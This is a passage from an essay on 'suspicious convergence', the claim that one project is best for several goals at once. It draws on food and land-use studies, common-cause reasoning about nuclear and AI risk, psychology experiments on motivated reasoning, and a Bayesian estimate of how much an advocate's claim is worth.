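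Clark and colleagues found that foods that did well on one measure of health often did well on the others, and that the same was true of the environmental measures. Healthier foods also tended to have lower environmental impacts. Red meat, processed or not, had the largest environmental impacts and was consistently associated with the largest increases in disease risk. The main exception was processed food high in sugar, which is bad for health but can have a relatively low environmental impact.

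A later study, *A matrix approach to visually communicate simultaneously the environmental and health impacts*, sorts the 30 most commonly eaten food groups into a grid with three levels for health and three for the environment. Healthier foods again generally had lower environmental impacts. The exceptions were fish and some highly processed foods.

This is good evidence that a food chosen for health will usually do well for the environment, but weaker evidence about which food is best, because much of the agreement is about what to avoid. Two rankings can both put beef near the bottom but differ on whether lentils or apples belong at the top.

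Broad categories also hide large differences. The grid puts beef, pork and processed meats in the same cell, even though beef has an exceptionally high carbon footprint. Someone who switched from beef to pork could cut their emissions considerably without moving to a healthier category.

### The dispute over vegan diets

Food also prompted one of the livelier disputes about suspicious convergence. Lewis doubted that one diet could be best for animals, the environment, health and taste. He did not dispute the more modest claim that veganism is best for animals, generally better than eating meat for the environment and health, and worse for taste. But he thought it would be surprising if the healthiest possible diet contained no animal products.

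One commenter, paraphrasing a half-remembered blog post, replied that several of veganism's advantages follow from the fact that animals evolved to avoid being eaten. This makes them inefficient at producing food, because they use much of the energy in their feed for moving and thinking instead of growing flesh. Producing meat therefore takes more land and fresh water than producing plants, and causes more emissions. The same evolutionary history makes animals suffer when people farm them. On this account, we should expect a diet that is good for animals to be good for the environment too.

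This makes the claim about all four goals more likely, but not by enough. If there were a hundred diets and the goals were otherwise unrelated, identical rankings for animals and the environment would raise the chance that one diet is best for all four goals from one in a million to only one in ten thousand.

The commenter admitted that health and taste don't clearly follow from the same fact, and that veganism may be merely adequate for both. Lewis had a similar view. In his answer to the reader who argued that vegan diets are a large class, he agreed that there was a clear case for veganism on animal welfare and that one would expect this to correlate with environmental impact, but less so with health and taste. He wouldn't have been very surprised if the diet with the lowest environmental impact included some animal products, and he'd have been even less surprised if the healthiest one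 did. For the tastiest diet, he was pretty confident. (Another commenter, who isn't vegan, disagreed about taste, and said that the most vegan dishes are the safest bet in an unfamiliar cuisine.)

The food studies suggest that both of them may have underrated the connection between health and the environment. But the exceptions support Lewis's doubts about a single winner. The two goals conflict for some foods, such as fish, which a diet designed only for health might well include. And because sugar is vegan, a diet of soft drinks and sweets could do fairly little harm to animals and the environment but be terrible for the person eating it.

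### Climate and clean air

Energy policy follows the same pattern. Burning coal releases carbon dioxide, along with soot and sulphur that damage people's lungs, so replacing coal with wind or solar power helps both the climate and public health. But the best measures for each goal differ. Removing sulphur from diesel makes the air cleaner but does almost nothing for the climate. Switching a power station from coal to gas cuts nearly all its sulphur pollution but only about half its carbon dioxide emissions.

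Location also matters much more for health than for the climate, because soot does most of its harm where many people breathe it, while a ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted. A health funder would therefore start with dirty power stations upwind of large cities, and a climate funder would start wherever cutting a ton of carbon dioxide costs least.

### Rates for the four strengths of claim

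Some kinds of project are more likely than others to have any co-benefit. Every restoration plan in the Atlantic Forest model stored carbon and helped species. When people competed over the same ecosystem, only a fifth to a third of the records contained a synergy. A project that takes money, land or attention away from the second goal is more like the cases of competition, so its overall effect on that goal may not be positive.

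For the stronger claims, the bell-curve model gives these odds that the best of a hundred projects for one goal also does well on another.

| Result on the second goal | Unrelated goals | Correlation of 0.12, as in the Atlantic Forest | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the top half | 50% | 62% | 92% |
| In the top 5% | 5% | 9% | 33% |
| First | 1% | 2% | 11% |

The last column is only a guess at how closely health and environmental impact go together for food. If it is about right, a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a project is near-optimal for a second goal is between one in eleven and one in three. The chance that it is the very best for that goal is between one in fifty and one in nine. The Atlantic Forest figures are also rough, because a square's value for species depends on which other squares planners restore.

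Counting success stories would give much higher rates, but they are a biased sample because people seldom report that they looked for a co-benefit and found none. The studies of land and food avoid most of this bias because they scored every option on a list, whether or not anyone was promoting it.

It is less clear how well these rates carry over to nuclear and AI risk. The correlation between carbon and wildlife was low even though both are goals for the same land. Nuclear weapons and AI are different technologies, and mostly different people and institutions manage them. That suggests starting near the bottom of the range and moving up only for a specific reason, such as a common cause of the kind that connects animal welfare with the environment.

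## Reasons to expect one intervention to serve two goals

A convergence claim deserves more credit than the base rates suggest if there is a specific reason for both goals to favour the same project. There are four good candidates: one goal may depend on the other, both may have a common cause, the evidence on the second goal may be too poor to be a better guide, or the person choosing may have very few options. These reasons support claims of different strengths.

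### One goal depends on the other

In *Existential risk as common cause* (2018), Gavin Leech, posting as technicalities, considers a person who thinks only art makes life worth living. Human extinction would destroy all art and prevent any more from being made, so this person has a reason to help prevent extinction. The same argument works for almost anything people value. Leech borrows Caspar Oesterheld's list of more than a hundred values, which includes friendship, knowledge, punctuality and envy.

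Most people agree that the end of the world would be bad, as Leech admits. It is harder to show that preventing it is the most important thing to do. This is true only if extinction is fairly likely fairly soon and people can do something about it. If both conditions hold, Leech thinks it implausible that one lifetime of promoting art directly could outweigh all the art of the future.

People with different goals can share a reason to support a project even if it isn't the best project for each goal. Suppose the expected amount of art in the future is the chance that humanity survives multiplied by the amount of art there will be if it does. A project that raises the chance of survival from 80% to 80.8% increases expected art, friendship and knowledge by 1% each, so people who care about any of these have a reason to support it. But a campaign that increased the amount of art in any future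 where humanity survives by 2% would be twice as good for the art lover, and might do nothing for knowledge.

Leech is in effect betting that nobody can find such a campaign. That's a reasonable bet for someone who counts distant generations fully, because few campaigns for the arts change anything for even a century. (One person's effect on the chance of survival is also tiny, so the bet isn't a certain one.)

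Leech lists many kinds of people who can ignore the argument, including egoists, people who prioritise duties to those close to them, and people who think life is bad on balance. Others may want to honour a value rather than promote it, a distinction Leech takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Someone who honours honesty tells the truth, but doesn't try to maximise honesty in the universe.

The argument is harder to apply to people who care only about those already alive. One commenter cited an estimate that reducing existential risk costs $100,000 per present life saved, nearly thirty times his figure of $3,500 for the Against Malaria Foundation. Another replied with estimates of $3 to $1,000 for work on AI, and as little as $0.20 for work on emergency foods. Because these estimates differ so widely, this group can't use the argument to decide what to fund.

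The most important limit of Leech's argument for judging a convergence claim is that it applies in only one direction. A project that protects survival also protects opera, because opera depends on survival. But survival doesn't depend on opera, so the argument doesn't show whether a gift to the opera house makes extinction less likely. Oliver wanted a reason to keep giving to the opera, but the argument is a reason for him to stop.

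So when several goals share a precondition, there is reason to expect a project that protects it to help them all, possibly by a great deal. This reasoning doesn't extend to projects chosen to advance one of those goals. It also doesn't show that reducing one threat to the precondition reduces another. Someone who values survival has a reason to worry about both nuclear war and AI, but a project against nuclear war doesn't necessarily make AI safer. The two kinds of project may compete for that person's money.

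Leech also notes that most people could go back to promoting their own values directly if existential risk organisations ran out of useful ways to spend money, and that convergence of this kind is often suspicious.

### Both goals have a common cause

If two dangers have a common cause, one change can reduce both, as closing a coal plant reduces both carbon emissions and dirty air. For nuclear weapons and AI, a possible common cause is hostility between great powers, which Founders Pledge's thesis about cooperation would address. In a simple causal diagram, four arrows lead to the two dangers:

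- Hostility between great powers → nuclear catastrophe
- Hostility between great powers → AI catastrophe
- Other causes, such as equipment failures → nuclear catastrophe
- Other causes, such as design mistakes → AI catastrophe

A project that reduces hostility between great powers can lower AI risk only through the effects of hostility. It can therefore remove at most the share of AI risk that would vanish if hostility did. If that share is 20%, even ending all such hostility would leave 80% of the risk in place.

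Real projects won't come close to the cap. Suppose the chance of a nuclear catastrophe this century is 5%, and 60% of that risk depends on hostility. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and 20% of that risk depends on hostility. A large diplomatic programme reduces hostility by 1%, and the part of each risk that depends on hostility also falls by 1%.

- Nuclear risk falls by 5% × 60% × 1%, or 0.03 percentage points.
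- AI risk falls by 10% × 20% × 1%, or 0.02 percentage points.

The dedicated alternative is a research programme that costs the same and removes 0.5% of the AI risk that doesn't involve hostility. It lowers total AI risk by 10% × 80% × 0.5%, or 0.04 percentage points.

The diplomatic programme's co-benefit, a reduction in AI risk, is two-thirds as large as its main benefit but only half as large as the reduction the research would achieve. A donor who cares only about AI should therefore fund the research, while one who cares equally about both risks should fund the diplomacy, because it removes 0.05 points of risk in total.

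A common cause with a low share of the risk can still yield a large co-benefit if it is unusually easy to change. In the example, other causes account for four times as much AI risk as hostility does. The diplomacy would therefore reduce AI risk as much as the research if the same money removed four times as large a fraction of hostility as of the other causes. It removes only twice as large a fraction, so it reduces AI risk half as much. To match the research, the fraction would have to be nine times as large if hostility's share were 10%, and equal if its share were 50%.

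Advocates can overstate a co-benefit by naming a common cause much broader than what their project changes. A dialogue among nuclear experts might reduce hostility over missiles but have little effect on competition over AI. If only a quarter of the reduction in hostility carries over to AI, the co-benefit in the example drops from 0.02 to 0.005 points. That is an eighth of what the research achieves.

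The shares can also mislead because they may add up to more than 100% across causes. If a catastrophe would require both hostility and a design mistake, removing either one would prevent it. Diplomats and engineers could then each truthfully say that most of the risk depends on the cause they work on. So even if one cause has a large share, another may have an equally large share and be easier to change.

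Two causes can also share a bottleneck, such as a shortage of people with a certain skill. Lewis credits Carl Shulman with the idea that work on global health and existential risk probably help each other more through shared infrastructure and expertise, including advice on careers and the taxation of gifts, than through their direct effects. These benefits are capped too. If bad tax advice costs a cause 2% of its donations, perfect advice can increase them by only about 2%.

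A common cause strongly supports the claim that a project has some co-benefit. The project may well beat most alternatives if it changes the part of the cause that matters to the second goal, and if a large share of the second risk comes from that part. To show that the project is near-optimal, an advocate also has to show that the common cause is easier to change than the other causes of the second risk.

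### The evidence on the second goal is poor

Participants in an online discussion in March 2024 disagreed about what to conclude when nobody has good evidence about any project for the second goal. The discussion followed the philosopher Chappell's essay *EA "Worldviews" Need Rethinking* (2024), which suggested that a large funder could justify supporting global health charities because healthy, productive people reliably add to humanity's capacity to solve future problems. A commenter, Vasco Grilo, thought it would be a little suspicious if the best charities for health were also the best for building that capacity. He offered alternatives, such as improving decisions in important institutions and safeguarding liberal democracy.

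Another commenter, Arepo, replied that people put far too much weight on Lewis's essay, which he considered speculative and without real-world grounding. He gave examples of projects that seem to serve several goals:

- One of the best climate charities also seems to be among the best for air pollution.
- Treating children for parasitic worms seems to help their education.
- Growing meat from cells could spare animals and also help prevent climate change.

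A third commenter, jackva, answered that these examples show correlated benefits, but not that the same intervention is best for both goals. The best measures for clean air differ from the best for the climate, and the best meat substitute also depends on the goal. Someone who wants to spare animals would probably replace chicken first, since it takes far more chickens than cattle to produce the same amount of meat, while someone who wants to protect the climate would start with beef. The deworming example is also doubtful because, as Ben Millwood pointed out, economic benefits, presumably through education, were the main reason people considered deworming effective, rather than a surprising extra.

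Arepo then made a narrower claim. He agreed that the best project for one goal is very unlikely to be the best for another. But he thought that if there is good evidence that a project is the best for goal A, and perhaps also that it ranks high for goal B, people should assign a fairly high prior (a probability set before looking at direct evidence) to it ranking high or even first for a related goal C. Where direct evidence about C exists, he thought people should use that instead. Where every option for C is speculative, as he thinks is true of the far future, the prior should have much more weight.

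When jackva asked where this intuition came from, Arepo said that good outcomes tend to cluster. Healthier people build richer economies, and having more rich countries should make global catastrophes less likely and recovery from them easier. He also thought that people who get quick feedback on their work are less prone to bias and more likely to close a failing project.

The earlier bell-curve model gives a rough idea of how high the prior should be. If A, B and C each have a correlation of 0.5 with the others, the best of a hundred projects for A has about a one-in-three chance of being near-optimal for C. If that project is also two standard deviations above average for B, the chance rises to about 43%. When the correlations are only 0.12, as for carbon and species in the Atlantic Forest, the same result for B raises the chance from 9% to 12%. Success on a second goal is useful evidence,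 but the correlation matters much more, and it is hard to estimate when C is obscure.

Arepo's link from health to stability helps with this because it gives a reason to expect a positive correlation. But it is an argument from a common cause, so anyone who relies on it should ask how much of the danger of global catastrophe depends on poverty.

Lewis concedes that a proxy, a goal that stands in for another, can beat direct estimation when it is the better predictor. But an advocate has to explain why their chosen proxy is the best one. Poverty relief, animal welfare and liberal democracy could all serve as proxies for a good long-term future, and ignorance about the far future is no reason to prefer one over another. Lewis observed that almost everyone who favoured poverty relief as the proxy had already been committed to it, and that the same was true of animal welfare.

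Adopting a proxy can also change which projects look best. Rohin Shah argued that a funder who really wanted to build capacity would spend more on education and favour people more able to contribute in future, which could mean turning away from the very poorest. He also thought the funder would either stop focusing on infant deaths or start funding work to raise birth rates.

Chappell disagreed. He thought saving lives might be so much cheaper in poor countries that working there would still be better, and that preventing infant deaths was a very cheap way to add capacity. He also recalled that GiveWell, which evaluates charities, had looked for promising education projects and found none. He could be right about all of this, but the existing health charities will still rank highest only if several separate claims are true.

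When evidence is poor, it is therefore reasonable to guess provisionally that the best intervention for one goal also does well for a related one. If there is an independent reason to expect a high correlation between interventions' effects on the two goals, it can be a serious possibility that the same intervention is close to the best for both. The guess should carry less weight as direct evidence comes in.

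### There are few options

The same option is much more likely to be best for more than one goal when there are few options, and an individual may have only a few. A surgeon near the end of her career, for example, may have few realistic ways to do much good, and one of them could easily be the best for several goals. Lewis acknowledges that personal fit and the drawbacks of changing course can be reasons for people to stay in their careers, though he doubts that they explain how often people do.

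A 2021 forum post, *convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism*, makes a similar point about two people deciding how to do good. Longtermism is roughly the view that making the far future go well is extremely important because the future could be so large, and the post uses neartermism for any other view. A programmer might research AI safety as a longtermist, but take a well-paid job and donate money as a neartermist. A policymaker might improve whatever institutions they can influence, whichever view they hold.

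Most of the post makes a broader case. It offers ten admittedly weak arguments that it would not be surprising if longtermists and neartermists favoured the same projects. For example:

- Politicians seldom think more than a couple of years ahead, so the rest of living people's lives is neglected along with the far future.
- On one set of estimates, a person's yearly chance of dying in an existential catastrophe is about 1 in 600, roughly thirty times the post's figure for malaria.
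- Long-term planners usually set goals for the next 10 to 25 years, which is well within the lifetimes of many people alive today.

A commenter replied to each argument, mainly objecting that people who care about the same problem or period can still have reason to choose different projects. If politicians neglect the next few decades, the best projects for those decades may differ from the ones people usually fund, but they needn't be the best for the far future. Existential catastrophe may be a more likely cause of death than malaria, but preventing it could be so difficult that mosquito nets still save more people alive today per dollar. And someone planning the next 25 years to benefit the far future would build different capacities from someone planning them to benefit people alive now.

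The commenter also thought that a project can help one goal and harm the other. For example, economic growth benefits people now, but on average it would increase AI capabilities more than AI safety. Feedback on a project's short-term effects also doesn't show how large its long-term effects are, or even whether they are good. This last objection also applies to Arepo's argument from feedback.

In reply, the post's author gave examples from experience. British policy work had brought longtermists and neartermists into one coalition, because both thought government was too short-sighted. An organisation that starts new charities had ranked better government planning for risks such as pandemics very high among its neartermist policy ideas. The author also knew people who worked for longtermist organisations, which needed talent, and donated to neartermist ones, which needed money.

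The people who work for one cause and donate to another are poor evidence for convergence, because they chose a different option for each cause. The other examples come from policy, where the comparison with the programmer already suggests convergence is more likely. The author admitted that the case felt "a bit contrived" and that someone could probably make a similar list of arguments for divergence.

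In *The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher Thorstad states a more precise version of the thesis, though he does not defend it. In this version, the option that does the most good in the short term will often be near-best for the long term, which might mean achieving at least 90% of the greatest long-term benefit available. This can be much harder than ranking in the top few per cent. If the best project is worth 50 times the median, the best project for one goal typically achieves well under 90% of the greatest benefit available for the other, even at a correlation of 0.9.

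Thorstad mentions that economic growth might qualify, but he thinks most of the examples used to support longtermism are not near-best for the short term. One of his examples is a survey that has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, for $70 million. The survey may have been an excellent purchase for the far future. But an asteroid that large hits the Earth about once in 600,000 years, so people alive today can expect very little benefit from it.

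Having only a few options can support even the strongest claim, that one option is best for both goals, but only for the person whose options are limited. A specialist in nuclear policy may be right that the best thing she can do about AI is to keep working with the officials she already knows. But a foundation deciding whether to fund her could instead pay a programmer to do AI safety research, so her lack of options doesn't give it a reason to think that the grant is close to the best it could do about AI.

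## Telling motivated reasoning from a real discovery

In 1976 the political scientist Robert Jervis described how neatly people's opinions lined up in the debate over banning nuclear tests. Supporters of a ban believed that testing seriously endangered health, would not lead to much better weapons, and caused international tension. Opponents usually believed the opposite on all three points. But a test's danger to health has nothing to do with its military value, so there was no reason to expect a person's view of one to predict their view of the other. Once people lean towards a decision, they bring their other beliefs into line until none of them counts against it, which Jervis called "belief overkill".

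Some agreement of this kind is harmless. Suppose the three beliefs are unrelated, opinion on each is evenly split, and people support the ban whenever at least two of the three favour it. A quarter of supporters would then hold all three beliefs, and a quarter of opponents would hold all three opposite ones. If most people on both sides agree with their own side on all three, something must connect the beliefs. People may wish to avoid hard choices, or they may trust the same experts on every subject.

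Convergence claims are tempting because people who believe them can avoid hard choices. In *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, Worsnip imagines a socialist politician with deep ties to the labour movement, which wants to protect its members' jobs from foreign competition. Many economists argue that such protection keeps people in developing countries poor, and the politician would hate to contribute to that. But he believes the economists are wrong and that free trade would hurt the world's poor as well. He may be right, but his belief also saves him from choosing between two groups he cares about.

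### Experiments on wanting and believing

In *Belief-Overkill in Political Judgments*, Baron quotes Jervis's account and looks for the same pattern in American opinion surveys. In 1972, views on abortion were almost uncorrelated with support for the Republican Party (−0.05). By 2004 the correlation was 0.19, and opponents of abortion had become somewhat more likely to hold conservative views on jobs policy. Baron suspects that voters joined the party because of abortion and then adopted its economic views. The surveys can't settle this, because voters could instead have changed parties to match economic views they already held.

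Baron therefore ran an experiment with invented candidates, so that nobody could have prior loyalty to them. Shortly after the 2004 election, 171 people each read about 36 pairs of candidates. The candidates in a pair differed on one moral issue, such as abortion, and one other issue, such as taxes on high incomes. Each candidate took the conservative side on one issue and the liberal side on the other. The subjects rated the candidates and then rated which candidate each issue favoured. Belief overkill would lead people who liked a candidate's position on abortion to judge that candidate's tax plan more favourably than the same plan from someone else.

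People's feelings about the moral issue affected their rating of the other issue, but only slightly. On a five-point scale, a one-point difference in how they felt about the moral issue moved their rating of the other by 0.09 points. The effect in the other direction was 0.01 points. People reversed their usual opinion of a position in fewer than 6% of cases, though when they strongly favoured a candidate, 83% of the reversals were in that candidate's favour. Some people never reported that the two issues conflicted, while others reported it every time, and the effect was stronger among those who rarely saw a conflict.

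People can also overrate a project just because they like it. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology from their overall feeling about it. People tend to think that riskier technologies are less beneficial, although in reality risk and benefit probably go together, since people rarely tolerate an activity that is both dangerous and useless.

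To test the idea, the researchers asked 54 Australian students to rate 23 items, from bicycles to pesticides, for risk and for benefit. About half had roughly five seconds per rating, which left little time for anything except a gut reaction. For each item, the researchers checked whether the students who thought it more beneficial also thought it less risky. The average correlation was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for those who could take their time. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were −0.71 for the hurried students and 0.07 for the others.

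In another experiment, students in Oregon read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of a technology. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, they lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.5 to 6.6 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.3 to 6.0, although the text had not discussed benefits. But the effect was not consistent. Texts changed the rating they were meant to change in half of all trials. In those trials, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time, did not change 31% of the time and moved the opposite way 23% of the time.

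An advocate with no money or reputation at stake could make the same mistake. Someone who has learned that a nuclear dialogue is good at preventing war will feel warmly towards it, and that feeling may raise their estimate of how much it helps with AI.

None of these experiments cleanly separates a wish from a reasonable inference. A person who doubts bad news about a favourite cause may have good grounds, because the news conflicts with everything else they know. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, got around this problem with a clever design:

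1. Subjects answered a factual question with a number, such as the American murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. They had to choose a number that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low.
2. A message then told them that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their guess. It came at random from a source that was always right or a source that was always wrong.
3. Subjects estimated the chance that the message came from the truthful source.

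Someone who thinks "higher" and "lower" are equally likely learns nothing about the source from hearing either one, so an unbiased person should trust both messages equally, whatever they believed beforehand.

On nine politically charged topics, the 897 of Thaler's subjects who preferred one party to the other rated messages that suited their party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics individually, and it was wider among stronger partisans. Thaler found the gap again a year later with new subjects. The subjects also trusted false messages more than true ones on these topics, because false messages pushed them further in the direction of their existing error.

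This is the best evidence here that wanting a conclusion changes how people reason about it, but it is also evidence that the bias in a single judgment is modest. If trust averaged 50%, a gap of 9 points would mean 54.5% trust in welcome messages and 45.5% in unwelcome ones. An unbiased person would give the same figures if they had evidence favouring the welcome conclusion by 1.2 to 1. Of the eight earlier experiments Thaler cites that gave people informative news, three found that people responded more to good news than to bad, and five did not.

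But a case for a project involves many judgments. If someone weighs ten considerations and tilts each in the project's favor by a factor of 1.2, their final odds will be about six times too high. They would turn a one-in-eleven chance that the project is near-optimal for a second goal into 38%, without any single error that a critic could easily point to. Thaler's experiment didn't test whether the bias accumulates like this, so the figure is only an illustration.

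However, the psychologists Zhang, Fishbach and Kruglanski reported in 2007 that when people learn that a means to one goal also serves others, they can come to think it less effective for each. A listener may therefore be too sceptical of a project that really does serve two goals. This scepticism doesn't reliably cancel out an advocate's enthusiasm, since one may be much stronger than the other.

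### Signs of rationalising

The most obvious question about an advocate is whether the commitment or the argument came first, but the answer is hard to check. As Lewis notes, Oliver can insist that he began supporting the opera only after an honest inquiry showed it was best for welfare, and a sceptic will struggle to prove otherwise.

Groups are easier to study than individuals. Lewis suggests comparing people who met the two causes in different orders. Suppose that 60% of people who worked on nuclear weapons before learning about AI think nuclear projects are among the best ways to reduce AI risk, but only 10% of people who learned about the causes in the opposite order agree. Both groups have heard the same arguments, so a difference that large suggests that people's views depend heavily on which cause they met first. It doesn't show which group is biased, since the AI specialists could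 be the ones who are attached to their own field.

Another sign is that a person's values change but their choices don't. Lewis saw this in donors who came to care mainly about the far future but kept recommending the same charities. The bell-curve model used earlier gives an idea of how often a choice should stay the same after such a change. Suppose someone who has chosen the best of a hundred projects for one goal starts to care equally about a second. If scores on the two goals have a correlation of 0.5, scores on the first correlate at about 0.87 with the combined scores, and the same project stays on top less than half the time. If the goals are unrelated, it stays on top about a quarter of the time. So one person who doesn't switch could easily be right, but if almost nobody in a large group switches, many of them are probably rationalising or haven't looked again.

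Lewis also warns about what he calls motivated stopping, where someone stops searching for reasons as soon as they find a good one. If a project is no better than average for the second goal, each consideration is as likely to count against it as for it. Someone who goes through the considerations in turn and stops at the first favourable one will look at only two on average, and has a 99.9% chance of finding one within the first ten. The point they find may be true, but it is very weak evidence, because they would have found something like it for almost any project.

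In the comments on Lewis's essay, one reader proposes judging a claim by its advocate's tone. It would be remarkable if funding the opera maximised human welfare, so someone who had discovered this should sound surprised. An advocate who treats it as natural may not have noticed how unlikely it was. The test is weak, though, because surprise is easy to fake and fades with time. There is also no reason to be surprised when two problems share an obvious cause, as coal smoke and carbon emissions do.

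A pattern of convenient beliefs is stronger evidence of motivated reasoning than a single one. Worsnip gives the example of a conservative Supreme Court justice who believes that judges should follow the original meaning of a law, whatever their own politics, and who always finds that this meaning supports the ruling she would have wanted anyway. One such match could be a coincidence, but many are hard to attribute to chance, especially if colleagues with different politics also keep finding that the original meaning supports the rulings they want.

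Similar doubts should arise when an organisation has presented the same project as a solution to poverty, then climate change, then pandemics, then AI risk, because each added goal makes it less likely that one project is close to the best option for all of them.

### Innocent explanations

Oliver might reply that opera lovers know the most about opera, so they would naturally be the first to see what it does for human welfare. Specialists sometimes notice what outsiders miss. A diplomat who has spent years in missile talks may know which officials will also handle AI talks, while an AI researcher may not.

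Lewis suggests some ways to tell insider knowledge from insider enthusiasm. One is to check whether the insiders have been right about related questions, for instance by reaching conclusions that everyone else later accepted. Another is to look at which way people move between causes. If the most careful thinkers keep switching their support from the opera to the Against Malaria Foundation, that counts against the opera.

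The direction in which people switch causes can also mislead us about which cause has better arguments. In his own circle, Lewis had the impression that more people moved from global poverty to far-future causes than the reverse, and that those who favoured the far future were, with many exceptions, better informed. That might be because the arguments for the far future are better, but poverty is also much better known. People who end up preferring the far future have therefore usually supported poverty charities first, while few people start with the far future and discover poverty later. We would see the same pattern of switching even if the arguments for the far future were worse. The order in which people encounter causes has a similar weakness as evidence, because people don't choose their first cause at random.

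Some people sound biased because others keep asking them to defend their field, as the then head of Giving What We Can explained in the comments. She said one conference invited her to argue for work on poverty, but she ended up making the case for building the effective altruism movement, and then gave a separate talk making the case against it. Anyone who heard only one of those talks would misjudge her views. It therefore helps to ask advocates for the best case against their own project. Those who were only presenting one side should be able to make it reasonably well, while those who have never considered the other side will probably struggle.

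Another commenter thought that effective altruists rationalise partly because they feel unable to admit to caring about one cause more than others. Someone who works on animal welfare because they love animals, but whose friends accept only arguments about doing the most good, will come up with such arguments. The commenter suggested making it acceptable to give the real reason. That seems sensible for judging convergence claims, because an advocate who can comfortably say "I'd support this even if it did nothing for AI" has less need to exaggerate what it does for AI.

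### Whether bias should count against a claim

Many people think that judging a belief by where it came from commits the genetic fallacy. On this view, a listener should ignore Oliver's love of opera and examine his arguments.

Lewis agrees that Oliver may be right, but he thinks it would be a mistake to look only at the arguments. Someone unsure whether God exists could ask a Christian apologist, who would give reasons for belief. The reasons might be good, but the apologist has probably selected them, so the impression they leave is a poor guide to the balance of all the reasons. The listener should discount that impression even if they can't find anything wrong with the reasons.

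Lewis also credits Stefan Schubert with an explanation of why this isn't a fallacy. When someone asserts a claim, people normally treat that as a reason to believe it. Evidence of bias can remove that reason without giving a reason to believe the opposite.

Worsnip makes the fullest case for taking motives into account, and applies it to people judging their own beliefs. If a belief suits a person's interests or desires, that is some evidence that motivated reasoning produced it. Motivated reasoning usually gives favourable evidence too much weight and unfavourable evidence too little, so the belief probably has less support than the person thinks. They should therefore become less confident in it, though Worsnip doesn't claim that they must give it up.

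Some philosophers reject the last step. Roger White points out that irrelevant things influence all our beliefs. He believes that the philosopher David Hume was born in 1711, and although he learned this only because he happened to study philosophy, that gives him no reason to doubt the date. Worsnip replies that studying philosophy doesn't suggest any fault in White's reasoning, whereas wanting a conclusion does. By the same reasoning, a nuclear expert's claim of a link with AI is more doubtful if she had a reason to hope for the link, but not just because she learned about it through her job.

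Eyal Tal objects that people should ignore signs of their own bias. If their evidence supports their belief, the sign is misleading, and if it doesn't, they should already have lowered their confidence, so the sign is superfluous. Worsnip answers that this would be good advice only for someone who never misjudges evidence. Ordinary people can't tell which situation they are in, and a sign of bias can alert them to a mistake they had missed. Worsnip seems right, because Tal's argument would also show that smoke alarms are pointless. An alarm is misleading when there is no fire, and superfluous when there is one, since people should already be leaving.

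White recommends that people who discover such an influence re-examine their arguments instead of simply lowering their confidence. But as Worsnip says, whatever biased the original examination will probably bias the new one. An opponent will also find it hard to expose the error. A rationalisation usually gives slightly too much weight to some evidence and too little to other evidence, and seldom contains an outright fallacy. Nobody can say exactly how much weight each piece of evidence deserves.

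It helps to separate what the evidence supports from what a particular person is justified in believing. According to Worsnip, Yuval Avnur and Dion Scott-Kakures hold that evidence of bias can undercut a belief, meaning that it weakens the connection between the person's reasons and their conclusion, as learning that a thermometer is faulty weakens the connection between its reading and the temperature. But they concede that this affects only whether the person holds the belief in a justified way. The evidence itself may still support it. If so, Oliver's motives could be a reason for Oliver to doubt himself, and for Eleanor to doubt his word, while a study of opera audiences would be worth exactly what it was worth before. (Worsnip thinks they concede too much.)

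In milder cases, which Yarandi calls "gray cases" in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, learning that something irrelevant influenced a belief makes a person worry about the belief but doesn't justify giving it up. The worry can still be a good reason to act. For a donor, the obvious step is to have someone with no stake in the answer review the project before the next payment.

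### What an advocate's word is worth

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much weight to give an advocate's claim. Suppose 2,000 projects each have an advocate, and 5% of the projects, or 100, are near-optimal for a second goal. Advocates of those 100 say so 90% of the time, which gives 90 true claims. Advocates of the other 1,900 make the same claim 60% of the time, which gives 1,140 false claims. Of the 1,230 claims, 90 are true, so hearing one should raise a listener's probability that the project is near-optimal from 5% to about 7%.

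Now suppose a disinterested assessor examines the same projects. The assessor also recognises 90 of the 100 good ones, but wrongly approves only 5% of the rest, or 95. Of the 185 approved projects, 90 are good, so the assessor's approval raises the probability that a project is good to about 49%.

The starting probability also matters. Here are the results for the range of starting estimates that the studies of land and food suggest, along with the figure for unrelated goals.

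| Chance before anyone speaks | After the advocate's claim | After the assessor's approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 7% | 49% |
| 1 in 11 | 13% | 64% |
| 1 in 3 | 43% | 90% |

An advocate's claim multiplies the odds that it is true by 1.5 (90% divided by 60%), while the assessor's approval multiplies them by 18. A listener therefore needs to know how often an advocate would make the claim if it were false. The best clue is whether the advocate ever says that a project they like doesn't help the other cause. If someone describes every project they like as excellent for AI safety, their claim doesn't change the odds.

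For the same reason, an advocate's concession is stronger evidence than an advocate's claim. In the example, advocates concede that their project is not near-optimal in 10 of the 100 cases where it is near-optimal and in 760 of the 1,900 where it isn't. The concession should lower the probability that the project is near-optimal from 5% to 1.3%, a much larger change in the odds than the claim produced.

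Many advocates may provide little more evidence than one. If ten advocates reached their conclusions independently, together they would raise the probability that the claim is true from 5% to about 75%. If nine of them are repeating what the tenth told them, the probability rises only to 7%. People who share a field usually share arguments, colleagues and funders, so the right figure is likely to be much closer to 7%.

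Bias by itself can't make a claim less likely than it was before the advocate spoke. An advocate who would say anything gives the listener no information, so the listener's estimate should stay the same. Faint praise is an exception. A paper co-written by the psychologist Hahn presents a version of Bayes' theorem that predicts when weak positive information will lower people's opinion of something. If a listener expects an advocate to lead with the best argument available, and the advocate leads with the fact that a nuclear dialogue once held a session on AI, the listener can reasonably conclude that there is no better argument. Mentioning a trivial co-benefit is therefore risky for an advocate.

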